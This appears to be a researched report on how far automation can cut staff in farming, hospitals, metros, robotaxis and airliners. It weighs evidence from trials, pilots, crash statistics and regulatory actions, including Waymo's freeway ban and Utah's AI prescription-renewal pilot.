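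Nobody yet has enough data to show that driverless tractors are safer than ordinary ones. Agri-Pulse reports that California officials found almost no injury figures, partly because accident reports don't distinguish driverless machines from ordinary ones. American farm work kills about 26 people per 100,000 workers a year, or roughly one per 7.7 million working hours. By the 3/T rule, showing that driverless machines are no deadlier would take about 23 million hours of operation without a death, nearly 100 times the total for SwarmFarm's fleet.

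### Rules for driverless farm machines

A California workplace safety rule from the 1970s requires self-propelled farm equipment to have an operator at the controls. The operator may stand beside the machine only if they are within 10 feet (3 metres) of the controls and have a clear view of its path, and the machine is moving at no more than 2 miles (3.2 kilometres) an hour. At that speed a tractor pulling a 6-metre seeder covers about 1.9 hectares an hour, compared with 6 hectares at 10 kilometres an hour.

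California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, allows driverless tractors only where no workers are in the danger zone. Its standards board rejected petitions from 2019 and 2021 to change the rule. In rejecting the second, the board said it would monitor a trial by the petitioner, Monarch Tractor. Monarch laid off 97 workers in November 2025. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the board's advisory committee, told The Mendocino Voice that unions wanted data from California farms, but that the existing rule made it impossible to collect.

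The board's staff have outlined four options, according to Agri-Pulse. California could allow only small, slow robots near people, require a driver or observer during testing, approve each machine before sale, or keep granting exemptions case by case without a new rule. Farm groups fear long delays if the agency has to approve every machine. Worker advocates want better data and clear safeguards first. By the end of August 2026 the board had not formally proposed a new rule, and in September AG Information Network of the West's *Farm Bureau Weighs In as California Legislative Session Ends* (2026) still described the matter as unfinished.

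Rules for driverless farm machines vary from place to place. US federal rules don't specifically address them, according to a document from the Cal/OSHA Standards Board. In Australia, where few laws directly govern their use on private land, grain growers and manufacturers began writing a code of practice modelled on one for driverless mining trucks. Many EU countries interpreted "driver in control" in the Machinery Directive to mean a person on site. A regulation adopted in 2023, due to replace the directive in January 2027, provides for a supervisor who can monitor and stop an autonomous machine remotely.

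## Running a hospital with fewer staff

Machines can increasingly handle a hospital's records, deliveries and scans, but washing, lifting and watching patients are much harder to automate. A nurse often does several of these tasks in one bedside visit, so automating one of them rarely lets a hospital manage with one fewer nurse.

| Work | What machines can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
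| Records and scheduling | Turn speech into notes, draft rotas | Check the notes, settle who works when |
| Moving supplies | Carry medicines and samples along mapped corridors | Load and unload, restock bedsides |
| Laboratory and pharmacy | Run blood tests, count and release medicines | Take samples, look into odd results, give the medicines |
| Diagnosis | Sort and mark scans, screen eyes for one disease | Examine patients, combine findings, choose treatment |
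| Watching patients | Measure heart rate and oxygen continuously | Judge alarms, notice what no sensor measures |
| Bedside care | Take some of the weight in lifting and turning | Wash, feed, dress and comfort |
| Procedures | Carry out parts of an operation in experiments | Operate, give anaesthetics, deal with complications |

### Records, supplies and the laboratory

*Opportunities, Challenges, and Future Directions for the Integration of Automation in Nursing* (Pepito, 2025) reviewed 73 papers and found five kinds of nursing work that suit automation: paperwork, medicines, monitoring, infection control and moving patients. Automating paperwork would save the most staff time. Speech recognition reportedly cut the time Mayo Clinic nurses spent on documentation by 40 percent. This figure comes from a single organisation, and a hospital where nurses have to correct many errors in the notes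 would save less.

Automated dispensing cabinets release medicines to nurses and keep count of the stock. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* cites a study in which the cabinets saved 32 minutes per eight-hour shift, or nearly 7 percent of a nurse's time. Hospitals that already have these cabinets can't make the same saving again.

The evidence for delivery robots is weaker. In one pilot, a robot called Moxi delivered medicines four times as fast as staff, but the figure for staff was anecdotal. A robot delivering medicines also needs someone to load it at the pharmacy and someone to unload it.

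Laboratories automated early because a blood tube is a standard object with a barcode. In a large laboratory, machines can move the tubes, run the tests and release results that fall within set limits. Technologists investigate the other results and maintain the machines.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that AI can save medical staff time comes from breast cancer screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI-supported process worked like this:

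1. A program gave each mammogram a risk score.
2. One radiologist read each low-risk mammogram, and two read each high-risk one.
3. The program marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.
4. The radiologists decided which women to call back for more tests.

The researchers then followed the women for two years to find interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. The counts in this table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

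| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.3 percent in the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women and by 44.2 percent in the full trial. If workload means the number of readings, radiologists made about 112 readings per 100 women instead of 200, so they read roughly seven in eight mammograms only once.

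Interval cancers were 12 percent less common with AI support, but chance could explain the difference. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20 percent or more, and it narrowly did so.

It is also unclear how much the extra detections helped the women. Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have gone unnoticed in that time if screening had missed them. Early treatment may have helped many of these women, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm. The improvement was in invasive cancers, which makes this less worrying. As Sánchez notes, the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

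At least one radiologist read each mammogram and remained responsible for the result. Jessie Gommers, the first author, told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI. The 44 percent saving applies only to reading screening mammograms, which is one part of a radiologist's job. Other staff still have to take the images. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

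### Why reading scans suits automation

Reading mammograms means checking thousands of similar images for cancer. Radiologists in screening programmes read hundreds a week, most of them without signs of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the Swedish trial, fewer than 1 percent of the women had a cancer that doctors found at screening or in the next two years. A program can therefore save a lot of time just by recognising the images that are very likely normal.

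Researchers can also measure the errors of people and machines in the same way, because within two years they know about most of the cancers that the screening missed. If an image is doubtful, a second radiologist can read it, and a short delay does little harm.

Sánchez describes a trial in which a program screened 900 diabetic patients for diabetic eye disease, using images of the eye, and no specialist checked its answers. It detected 87.2 percent of the patients who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those who didn't. In a clinic with no eye specialist, a program that misses 13 of every 100 cases may be much better than no screening. Doctors still treat the patients the program refers.

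AI can also improve diagnosis without saving staff time. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, a program marked possible growths on the video. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8 percent of patients with the program's help and 40.4 percent without it. A doctor still had to guide the camera and remove the growths.

Open-ended diagnosis is harder to automate because the doctor must decide what to ask and examine. In a trial reported by Sánchez, doctors working through written cases scored 76 percent with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Today's models are much stronger, but a hospital can't calculate staff savings from a model's score, because doctors using a model can score well below the model alone. On a ward, somebody also has to examine the patient and gather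 the facts that the written cases supplied.

### AI that renews prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which a program from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewals. It covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The program is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

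TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results the state published from the first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the program recommended renewing 72 and passed the other 28 to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with about 66 of the 72 recommendations and wanted more information about the rest. They thought about 9 of the 28 referrals were overcautious.

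A second doctor reviewed the recommendations that the first had questioned. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The program would have renewed about 2 requests in every 100 against the judgement of both doctors. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent review.

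If the program worked alone on the 72 requests, doctors would have only 28 left to decide. But the pilot has shown no such saving so far, because a licensed practitioner must authorise every request in the first phase, which was still under way after seven months. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit.

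In the second phase, doctors would check a 10 percent sample of the program's decisions. This would usually reveal common errors but may miss rare ones. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, there would be about ten dangerous renewals in 10,000, and doctors who checked a random 1,000 of the 10,000 would have a 37 percent chance of seeing none.

In April, the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to stop. It argued that a renewal is also a chance to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects. If the board is right, a program that only checks whether a renewal follows the guidelines does less than the doctor it replaces. But some doctors may approve routine renewals with little reassessment, and a patient who can't get an appointment may go without the drug.

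Utah has since allowed another company, Nolla Health, to issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Its AI program uses images of the face and a questionnaire to choose from a list of approved treatments, and does not treat severe acne. Under the company's plan, as reported in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, with up to 500 patients, the program prescribes directly and a doctor reviews each case afterwards. Doctors then check a monthly sample of 10 percent of cases, plus every case with a side effect.

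ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions only one doctor in the first stage, but in both accounts doctors stop approving prescriptions in advance after that stage. A later review can stop a bad treatment only after the patient has started it. Before each new stage, Nolla must show at least 95 percent agreement with doctors and no serious harm. Even 500 patients without serious harm would only show, by the 3/T rule, that the rate of serious harm is probably below about 1 in 170.

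### Robots at the bedside

Georgadarellis and colleagues watched nursing staff at a large teaching hospital in New England for 53 hours, mostly in 2023. They saw few robots in use and identified 78 barriers to introducing them. For example, patients differ in size, strength, language and understanding, and often behave unpredictably. The researchers conclude that robots currently suit background tasks best. They observed only day shifts at one hospital, but other evidence is also limited. An earlier overview of 13 reviews and 558 studies of robots in nursing found few rigorous studies of robots in real use.

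Disinfection is one of the easier hospital jobs to automate because the robot cleans the room when the patient is out. Pepito cites an Austrian hospital where robots using ultraviolet light removed 96.9 percent of bacteria from surfaces. People must stay out of the room while the light is on because it can injure skin and eyes.

Mechanical lifts, powered suits and beds that shift a patient's weight reduce the strain on staff, but not necessarily the number of staff needed. To move a patient with a hoist, someone has to fit the sling, keep tubes from catching and reassure the patient, and many hospitals require two people for the task. A robot that did this alone would have to detect signs of pain, respond if the patient grabbed the bed rail and be able to stop without leaving the patient hanging in the air.

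### Surgery

In 2025 a robot called SRT-H performed a key part of gallbladder removal after learning from videos of surgeons operating on pig cadavers. *Robot autonomously performs gallbladder surgery using AI trained on surgical videos* (Iversen, 2025) describes a sequence of 17 tasks, including identifying ducts, placing clips and cutting tissue. Researchers tested the robot on eight sets of gallbladders and livers removed from pigs, according to Medical Brief. Electronics360 reports that it succeeded every time but worked more slowly than a surgeon.

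With eight successes and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about three in ten. The animal organs had been removed from the body, so they also didn't bleed or move with breathing. The team's next aims included a complete autonomous operation, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* (2025).

In a later experiment, a robot completed appendix removals in three of four live rabbits (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*). The researchers had attached motion sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of the operation on four other rabbits. They used the recordings to train a program that controlled two robot arms.

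Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy. A surgeon supervised throughout and told the program when to move from one phase to the next, such as from lifting the appendix to cutting it. The program was supposed to recognise the phases itself, but it could not do so with the camera used in the live operations. The electric cutting tool could switch on only after a command had passed five checks, including one controlled by the operator.

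Humanoid robots have also removed gallbladders from live pigs, but surgeons controlled them by teleoperation (Cockerill, 2026, *World First*). Teleoperation could let a surgeon treat someone in a distant hospital, but it would still take up the surgeon's time. Surgery also needs people to give the anaesthetic, prepare the instruments and take over if something goes wrong, so none of these experiments shows that a hospital could run an operating theatre with fewer staff.

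### Watching patients

A monitor can measure a patient's heart rate and oxygen all night, while a nurse with six patients checks each one only occasionally. Software can combine these measurements to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Pepito cites an 18.2 percent fall in sepsis deaths after Johns Hopkins introduced such a system.

Other systems perform badly. Sánchez describes a sepsis model already in use that scored 0.63 in an independent test. This means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, it ranked the patient with sepsis as the more likely case 63 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

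Even a fairly accurate sepsis model can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a model detects 80 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of the other 950. It raises 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones. Someone has to check all 135 patients at the bedside, so automatic monitoring can add to nurses' work.

Acting on an alert without examining the patient can be dangerous. *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (Associated Press, 2025) describes a case in a Nevada emergency department, where the computer flagged a new patient for sepsis. The hospital's protocol required the nurse, Adam Hart, to give a large dose of intravenous fluid immediately. Hart then discovered that the patient was on dialysis, which removes fluid that failing kidneys cannot. The dose could have overloaded the patient's body with fluid and filled the lungs.

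Hart raised this with the supervising nurse, who told him to follow the protocol. The patient got a slow infusion instead, but only because a nearby doctor stepped in. The protocol's treatment would have been risky whether or not the patient had sepsis, so a more accurate alert would not have removed the danger. A rule that checked for kidney failure might have helped, but only if the new patient's record already mentioned it. The case also shows that having a person present is not enough, since the supervising nurse went along with the alert. Staff need the time to examine a patient and the authority to overrule an alert.

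Nurses also notice changes that nobody has asked them to measure. A nurse may see at breakfast that a patient who ate well yesterday makes no effort to eat, find while washing him that his legs are cold and blotchy, and notice while chatting that he has lost track of the day. None of these need trigger an alarm, but together they can be a reason to call a doctor. Douw and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients on general wards*, reviewed studies of nurses' worries about patients and listed 37 signs behind them, including changes in breathing and behaviour, and a conviction that something was wrong even when the nurse couldn't explain why.

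Cameras and sensors could eventually detect some of these signs. Until they do, a hospital that uses robots to deliver breakfast loses a chance for staff to observe patients, and its records won't show what was missed.

### Nurse numbers and deaths

Aiken and colleagues (2014), in *Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries*, studied about 420,000 surgical patients in 300 hospitals. Each extra patient per nurse was associated with about 7 percent higher odds of dying within 30 days of admission. If 13 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise die, 7 percent higher odds means about 14 deaths per 1,000, or about 18 more deaths a year in a hospital that treats 20,000 such patients annually.

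The study was observational, so the researchers did not assign nurses to hospitals at random. They allowed for differences such as the patients' ages, illnesses and operations, but hospitals with more nurses may also have better equipment, doctors or managers, which could explain part of the difference in deaths. The study can show that deaths and staffing are linked, but not, by itself, that removing one nurse would cause a given number of deaths.

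Stronger evidence comes from following hospitals as their staffing changes. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation* (McHugh et al., 2021) compared Queensland hospitals where the state had set minimum nurse numbers with hospitals the rule did not cover, before and after it took effect. Each one-patient reduction in nurses' workloads was associated with about 7 percent lower odds of death. Fixed differences between hospitals can't easily explain this result, although this study wasn't a randomised trial either.

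Neither study included nurses whose work was partly done by machines. If the harm comes from nurses having too little time, automation could reduce it. But saving time on paperwork would help less if the harm comes from nurses having too many patients to know and watch.

### Tired, mistaken and absent staff

People are also imperfect safeguards. Sánchez cites estimates that diagnostic errors affect about 12 million adult outpatients in the United States each year, and that about 795,000 people die or suffer permanent disability because of such errors. Attention declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. When wards are short of nurses, patients may get care late or not at all.

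Staff are also often absent. If a ward needs seven people at night and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being absent, all seven will turn up on only about 70 percent of nights. The fair comparison for a monitoring system is therefore a ward that is sometimes short-staffed.

This argument supports adding machines more strongly than it supports removing people. A machine can monitor a patient's oxygen level without tiring, while a nurse notices that the patient is confused. But the two checks are not fully independent. Sánchez reports experiments in which doctors reading scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Doctors may also lose skill after relying on AI for some time. A hospital should therefore test how well its staff and software work together, including on cases the software gets wrong.

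### How many people a 30-bed ward needs

Suppose a general ward has 30 patients and its staff work 12-hour shifts. Six nurses and three nursing assistants work by day, and five nurses and two assistants by night. Together they work 192 hours a day, and nurses work 132 of those hours.

For *A 36-Hospital Time and Motion Study* (Hendrich et al., 2008), nurses on general wards recorded how they spent their shifts. Documentation took 147.5 minutes a shift, or 35 percent of the time spent on nursing work and roughly 27 percent of the whole shift. Direct patient care took 81 minutes, and assessing patients and reading vital signs took 31.

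On the example ward, 27 percent of nurses' time is about 36 hours a day. If software cuts this by 40 percent, as at the Mayo Clinic, it saves about 14 hours a day. If cabinets and robots together save 32 minutes per eight hours on medicines and deliveries, which is the figure for cabinets alone, they save another 9 hours. The last column converts the hours into full-time jobs at 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

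| | Hours a day | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Present staffing | 192 | 33.6 |
| Saved on records | 14 | 2.5 |
| Saved on medicines and deliveries | 9 | 1.6 |
| Work left | 169 | 29.6 |
| Minimum cover (five people at all times) | 120 | 21.0 |

This estimate is generous. If the ward already has dispensing cabinets and its software saves only a tenth of the time spent on records, the total saving falls from 23 hours to fewer than 4.

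The 23 hours are also scattered, at about two hours per nurse per shift, often a few minutes at a time. To use them to cut staff, the ward would have to remove one nurse by day and one by night and share their patients among the others. Each nurse would then have 6 patients by day instead of 5, and 7.5 by night instead of 6. In the nine-country study, increases of this size were associated with 7 to 11 percent higher odds of death. The hospital could instead keep all eleven nurse shifts and let the nurses spend the two hours with patients.

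The minimum number of staff on a ward depends on what could happen at the same time. If a patient's heart stops on a 30-patient ward, one person presses on the chest, another helps the patient breathe and a third operates the defibrillator until the hospital's emergency team arrives. Meanwhile, lifting or turning one of the other patients can take two people. The ward therefore needs five staff. At least three should be nurses, so that two can deal with the emergency while one looks after the other patients. The staff must also be able to work without the hospital's computers during an outage.

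Lifting and turning patients also takes up staff time on ordinary nights. Suppose eight patients need turning every four hours and each turn takes two people ten minutes. A 12-hour night then has 24 turns, so two staff each spend four hours on them. The automation in the table would not shorten this work.

The ward's night shift now has seven people. Automating records and deliveries might reduce that to six. More capable machines could take over much of the remaining work, but the ward would still need five people for emergencies, plus a reserve to cover absences. If each person has a 5 percent chance of being absent, a rota of exactly five would leave the ward short on nearly one night in four.

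Two neighbouring wards could share a reserve nurse if she could reach either within a minute or two. A machine that let one person turn any patient safely might reduce the minimum staff from five to four. That would save 24 hours of cover aday, slightly more than all the automation of records, medicines and deliveries in the table would.

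## Running trains, cars and aircraft with fewer crew

Besides steering, drivers and pilots watch the doors and the way ahead, calm passengers and lead them out in an emergency, deal with fire and illness, talk to police and other officials, and move the vehicle if it fails. The table shows who or what does this work on a fully automatic metro, in a robotaxi (a driverless taxi) and in an airliner with one pilot at the controls.

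| Duty | Automatic metro | Robotaxi | Airliner with one pilot at the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the way ahead | Closed track, sensors | Cameras, radar, laser scanners | Pilot, instruments, air traffic control |
| Watch the doors | Door sensors, platform doors | Car's sensors, passengers | Cabin crew |
| Calm and evacuate passengers | Control room by loudspeaker, then staff who travel to the train | Remote staff by loudspeaker | Cabin crew |
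| Deal with fire and illness | Staff at the next station | Remote staff call emergency services | Cabin crew, while the pilot diverts |
| Talk to officials | Control room | Remote staff, software that reads hand signals | Pilot |
| Move a failed vehicle | Staff drive it or another train pushes it | Roadside staff, a tow truck or police | Pilots must land it |

An airliner's crew must be able to deal with almost any failure themselves, because the aircraft can't stop and wait for help as a metro train or a car usually can.

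### Trains on closed tracks

Fully automatic metros have the longest record of carrying passengers with no staff on board. Lille in France opened one in 1983, and by 2018 the International Association of Public Transport counted more than 1,000 kilometres of such lines in 42 cities. Train automation is graded by which duties staff still have.

| Grade | Starting and stopping | Watching the track | Working the doors | Emergencies on board |
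|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver, with automatic braking as a safeguard | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Machine | Driver | Usually the driver | Driver |
| 3 | Machine | Machine | Attendant | Attendant |
| 4 | Machine | Machine | Machine | Control room and travelling staff |

A train can't steer, so its computer mainly has to choose a speed. The signalling system tracks every train and sends each one a limit on how far it may go, and the train brakes if it is about to pass that point. Tunnels, viaducts and fences keep other traffic away, so the computer doesn't have to predict the movements of cyclists.

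Platform doors also prevent people from falling onto the track. Even an alert driver often can't save someone who falls in front of a train, because a train entering a station at 60 kilometres an hour needs about 140 metres to stop if it slows by one metre per second each second. Nuremberg and Vancouver run automatic trains without platform doors, but use sensors to stop the train if someone enters the track. Ordinary railways have level crossings and long stretches of open line, so the success of automatic metros is weak evidence that driverless trains would work there.

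Serious accidents on automatic lines have been rare. In Yokohama in 2019, a train set off backwards and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. The wire carrying the direction signal to the motors had broken, so they kept turning in their previous direction. The operator put drivers back on the trains for about three months, which was possible only because it still had staff who could drive them. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, more than 200 people were hurt when an automatic train collided with an empty one. A driver was moving the empty train manually, which was the fallback there, and the manual driving caused the accident.

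Automatic lines also tend to be newer and to have platform doors, so a simple comparison with older lines can't show how much of their safety comes from removing the driver.

Cohen and colleagues (2015), in *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways*, estimated that running metro trains without staff on board can cut staff numbers by 30 to 70 percent. The saving in wages depends on whether the remaining staff earn more. Limited data also suggested that automatic lines are more reliable. Some operators keep staff who move around the network. In Copenhagen, for example, metro stewards check tickets, help passengers and can drive a train by hand if its automation fails.

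### Waymo's safety record

Robotaxis have to cope with everything that fences keep off a metro line. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers as follows:

1. It counts its own crashes from reports that federal rules require, whoever was at fault.
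2. It works out a human crash rate from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways.
3. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ within a city.
4. It raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32 percent of them never reach the police.

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
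|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The first row amounts to about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74 percent, instead of 82. The improvement was greatest at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. It was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169.

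An independent study also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo cars from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that Waymo must report even trivial bumps, so the researchers counted only crashes serious enough for a police report. They found 64 in driverless operation. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that this was 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers had, although Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than the human rate. Waymo was only starting driverless work in Austin at the time, so that result probably rests on few miles. Waymo's own figures to June 2026 show 84 percent fewer injury crashes there.

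Critics object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so the figures can't show how the cars would perform in snow or on country lanes. Waymo partly answers this by comparing its cars with people driving in the same areas. It can't yet adjust for the time of day, which matters because crashes are more common late at night.

Another objection is that the human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says there are no public data good enough to compare its cars with taxi drivers. The average driver is a reasonable benchmark for a city that wants to know how robotaxis would change its traffic, but a bus company thinking of replacing sober, trained drivers would need a stricter one.

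Deaths are too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. By the 3/T rule, even 271 million miles without a death would only just show that Waymo's death rate is no higher than the national rate for 2025. The evidence on serious crashes is better. Waymo's cars had about three, where human drivers would have had 58. Even if Waymo was lucky and would normally have had nine, that is still about 85 percent fewer than human drivers.

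### The freeway ban

Waymo's comparison counts only crashes and leaves out freeways, where the company's cars had their worst problems in 2026. Most of those problems did not involve a crash.

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in late 2025. It paused them in May 2026 after cars had driven past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones, and in June it issued a recall over the same behaviour (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In July, after a software update, the cars began to return to freeways (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

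The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while workers cleared debris from a crash. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

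On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The department said it acted because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier restrictions and corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. To return, it must give the department evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles (Inquisitr, 2026, *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets*). Service on city streets was unaffected, and Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week there.

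Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. Both appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. At the end of November it was still working on a remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

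The other recall concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the cars by 6 November.

A recall doesn't always fix the problem. Federal investigators are also asking why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent it. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

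These incidents are consistent with the 82 percent figure, because a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone isn't counted as a crash. But the cones are the workers' only barrier, and a human driver who sees a closed lane almost always stays out of it. A city or state therefore needs to track dangerous mistakes as well as crashes. All the cars also run similar software, so a weakness in recognizing closures can appear across the fleet on the same night.

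### What remote assistants do

When a robotaxi's software can't work out how to proceed, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who looks at the camera images and answers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that assistants don't watch the cars continuously and that the software can reject their advice. Only a US-based event response team, which deals with crashes and emergency services, can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

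In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Keeping 70 assistants on duty day and night takes at least 294 full-time staff.

For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their assistants step in, and all of them refused to answer. Waymo's published numbers do allow an upper limit to be calculated. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and the cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week, so the assistants spent at most about 1.8 minutes per ride on average. That is far less time than a driver would spend, but the assistants could still be answering questions frequently.

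Markey's staff also found large differences between companies. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Tesla allows teleoperation, in which remote staff drive the car, at up to 10 miles (16 kilometres) an hour. Waymo requires its assistants in the Philippines to have a local driving licence but not an American one.

All seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. In at least one case, however, federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a human assistant had given the car wrong information. A human check adds little protection if the car's software gives more weight to the person's answer than to its own camera data.

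### The duties left on the street

A remote assistant can't physically wake a sleeping passenger, only talk to them. Austin recorded 99 emergency calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, according to TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. If the assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers must treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3 percent of the calls led to a hospital trip.

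Other small duties have become separate jobs. Companies pay nearby gig workers to shut doors that passengers have left open, and depot staff clean up vomit and spilled food. City workers and police sometimes have to move stalled cars, as they did with more than 60 Waymos after the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. US regulators are clearing the way for robotaxis without steering wheels (ABC News, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026), which could make stalled cars harder to move because a police officer would have no ordinary way to drive one off the road.

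Emergency scenes are the most serious case. After a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026, a Waymo stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route. A commander in the ambulance service described the incident at a city meeting, the Austin Chronicle reported. A taxi driver might also have blocked the street, but the ambulance crew could have shouted at him to move. In July, the US road safety agency urged robotaxi companies to stop their cars from driving through emergency scenes and obstructing ambulances.

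### One pilot at the controls

Large airliners must have at least two pilots, and long flights carry extra ones so the crew can take turns sleeping. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, which could let long flights operate with fewer pilots. A later step would be to have a single pilot for the whole flight.

A study of both ideas commissioned by the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody can sufficiently show that one pilot at the controls during the cruise is as safe as two. The main concerns were a pilot falling ill unnoticed, fatigue, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and physical needs such as going to the toilet.

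Pilot incapacity is the clearest problem. If a pilot collapses today, the pilot in the next seat notices and takes over. If the other pilot were asleep, the aircraft would have to detect the collapse and wake them. Suppose a lone pilot is suddenly incapacitated once in a million hours. Detection, waking and takeover could then together fail no more than once in 1,000 attempts to meet aviation's target of one catastrophic failure of a given kind in a billion hours.

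A resting pilot also needs time to become alert after waking. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) considered periods of 120 to 150 minutes in which one pilot flies alone while the other rests. On flights with two pilots, European guidance allows one to nap for at most 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery before taking the controls. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. In an emergency, the lone pilot would have to handle the fault while also briefing a colleague who has been asleep for two hours.

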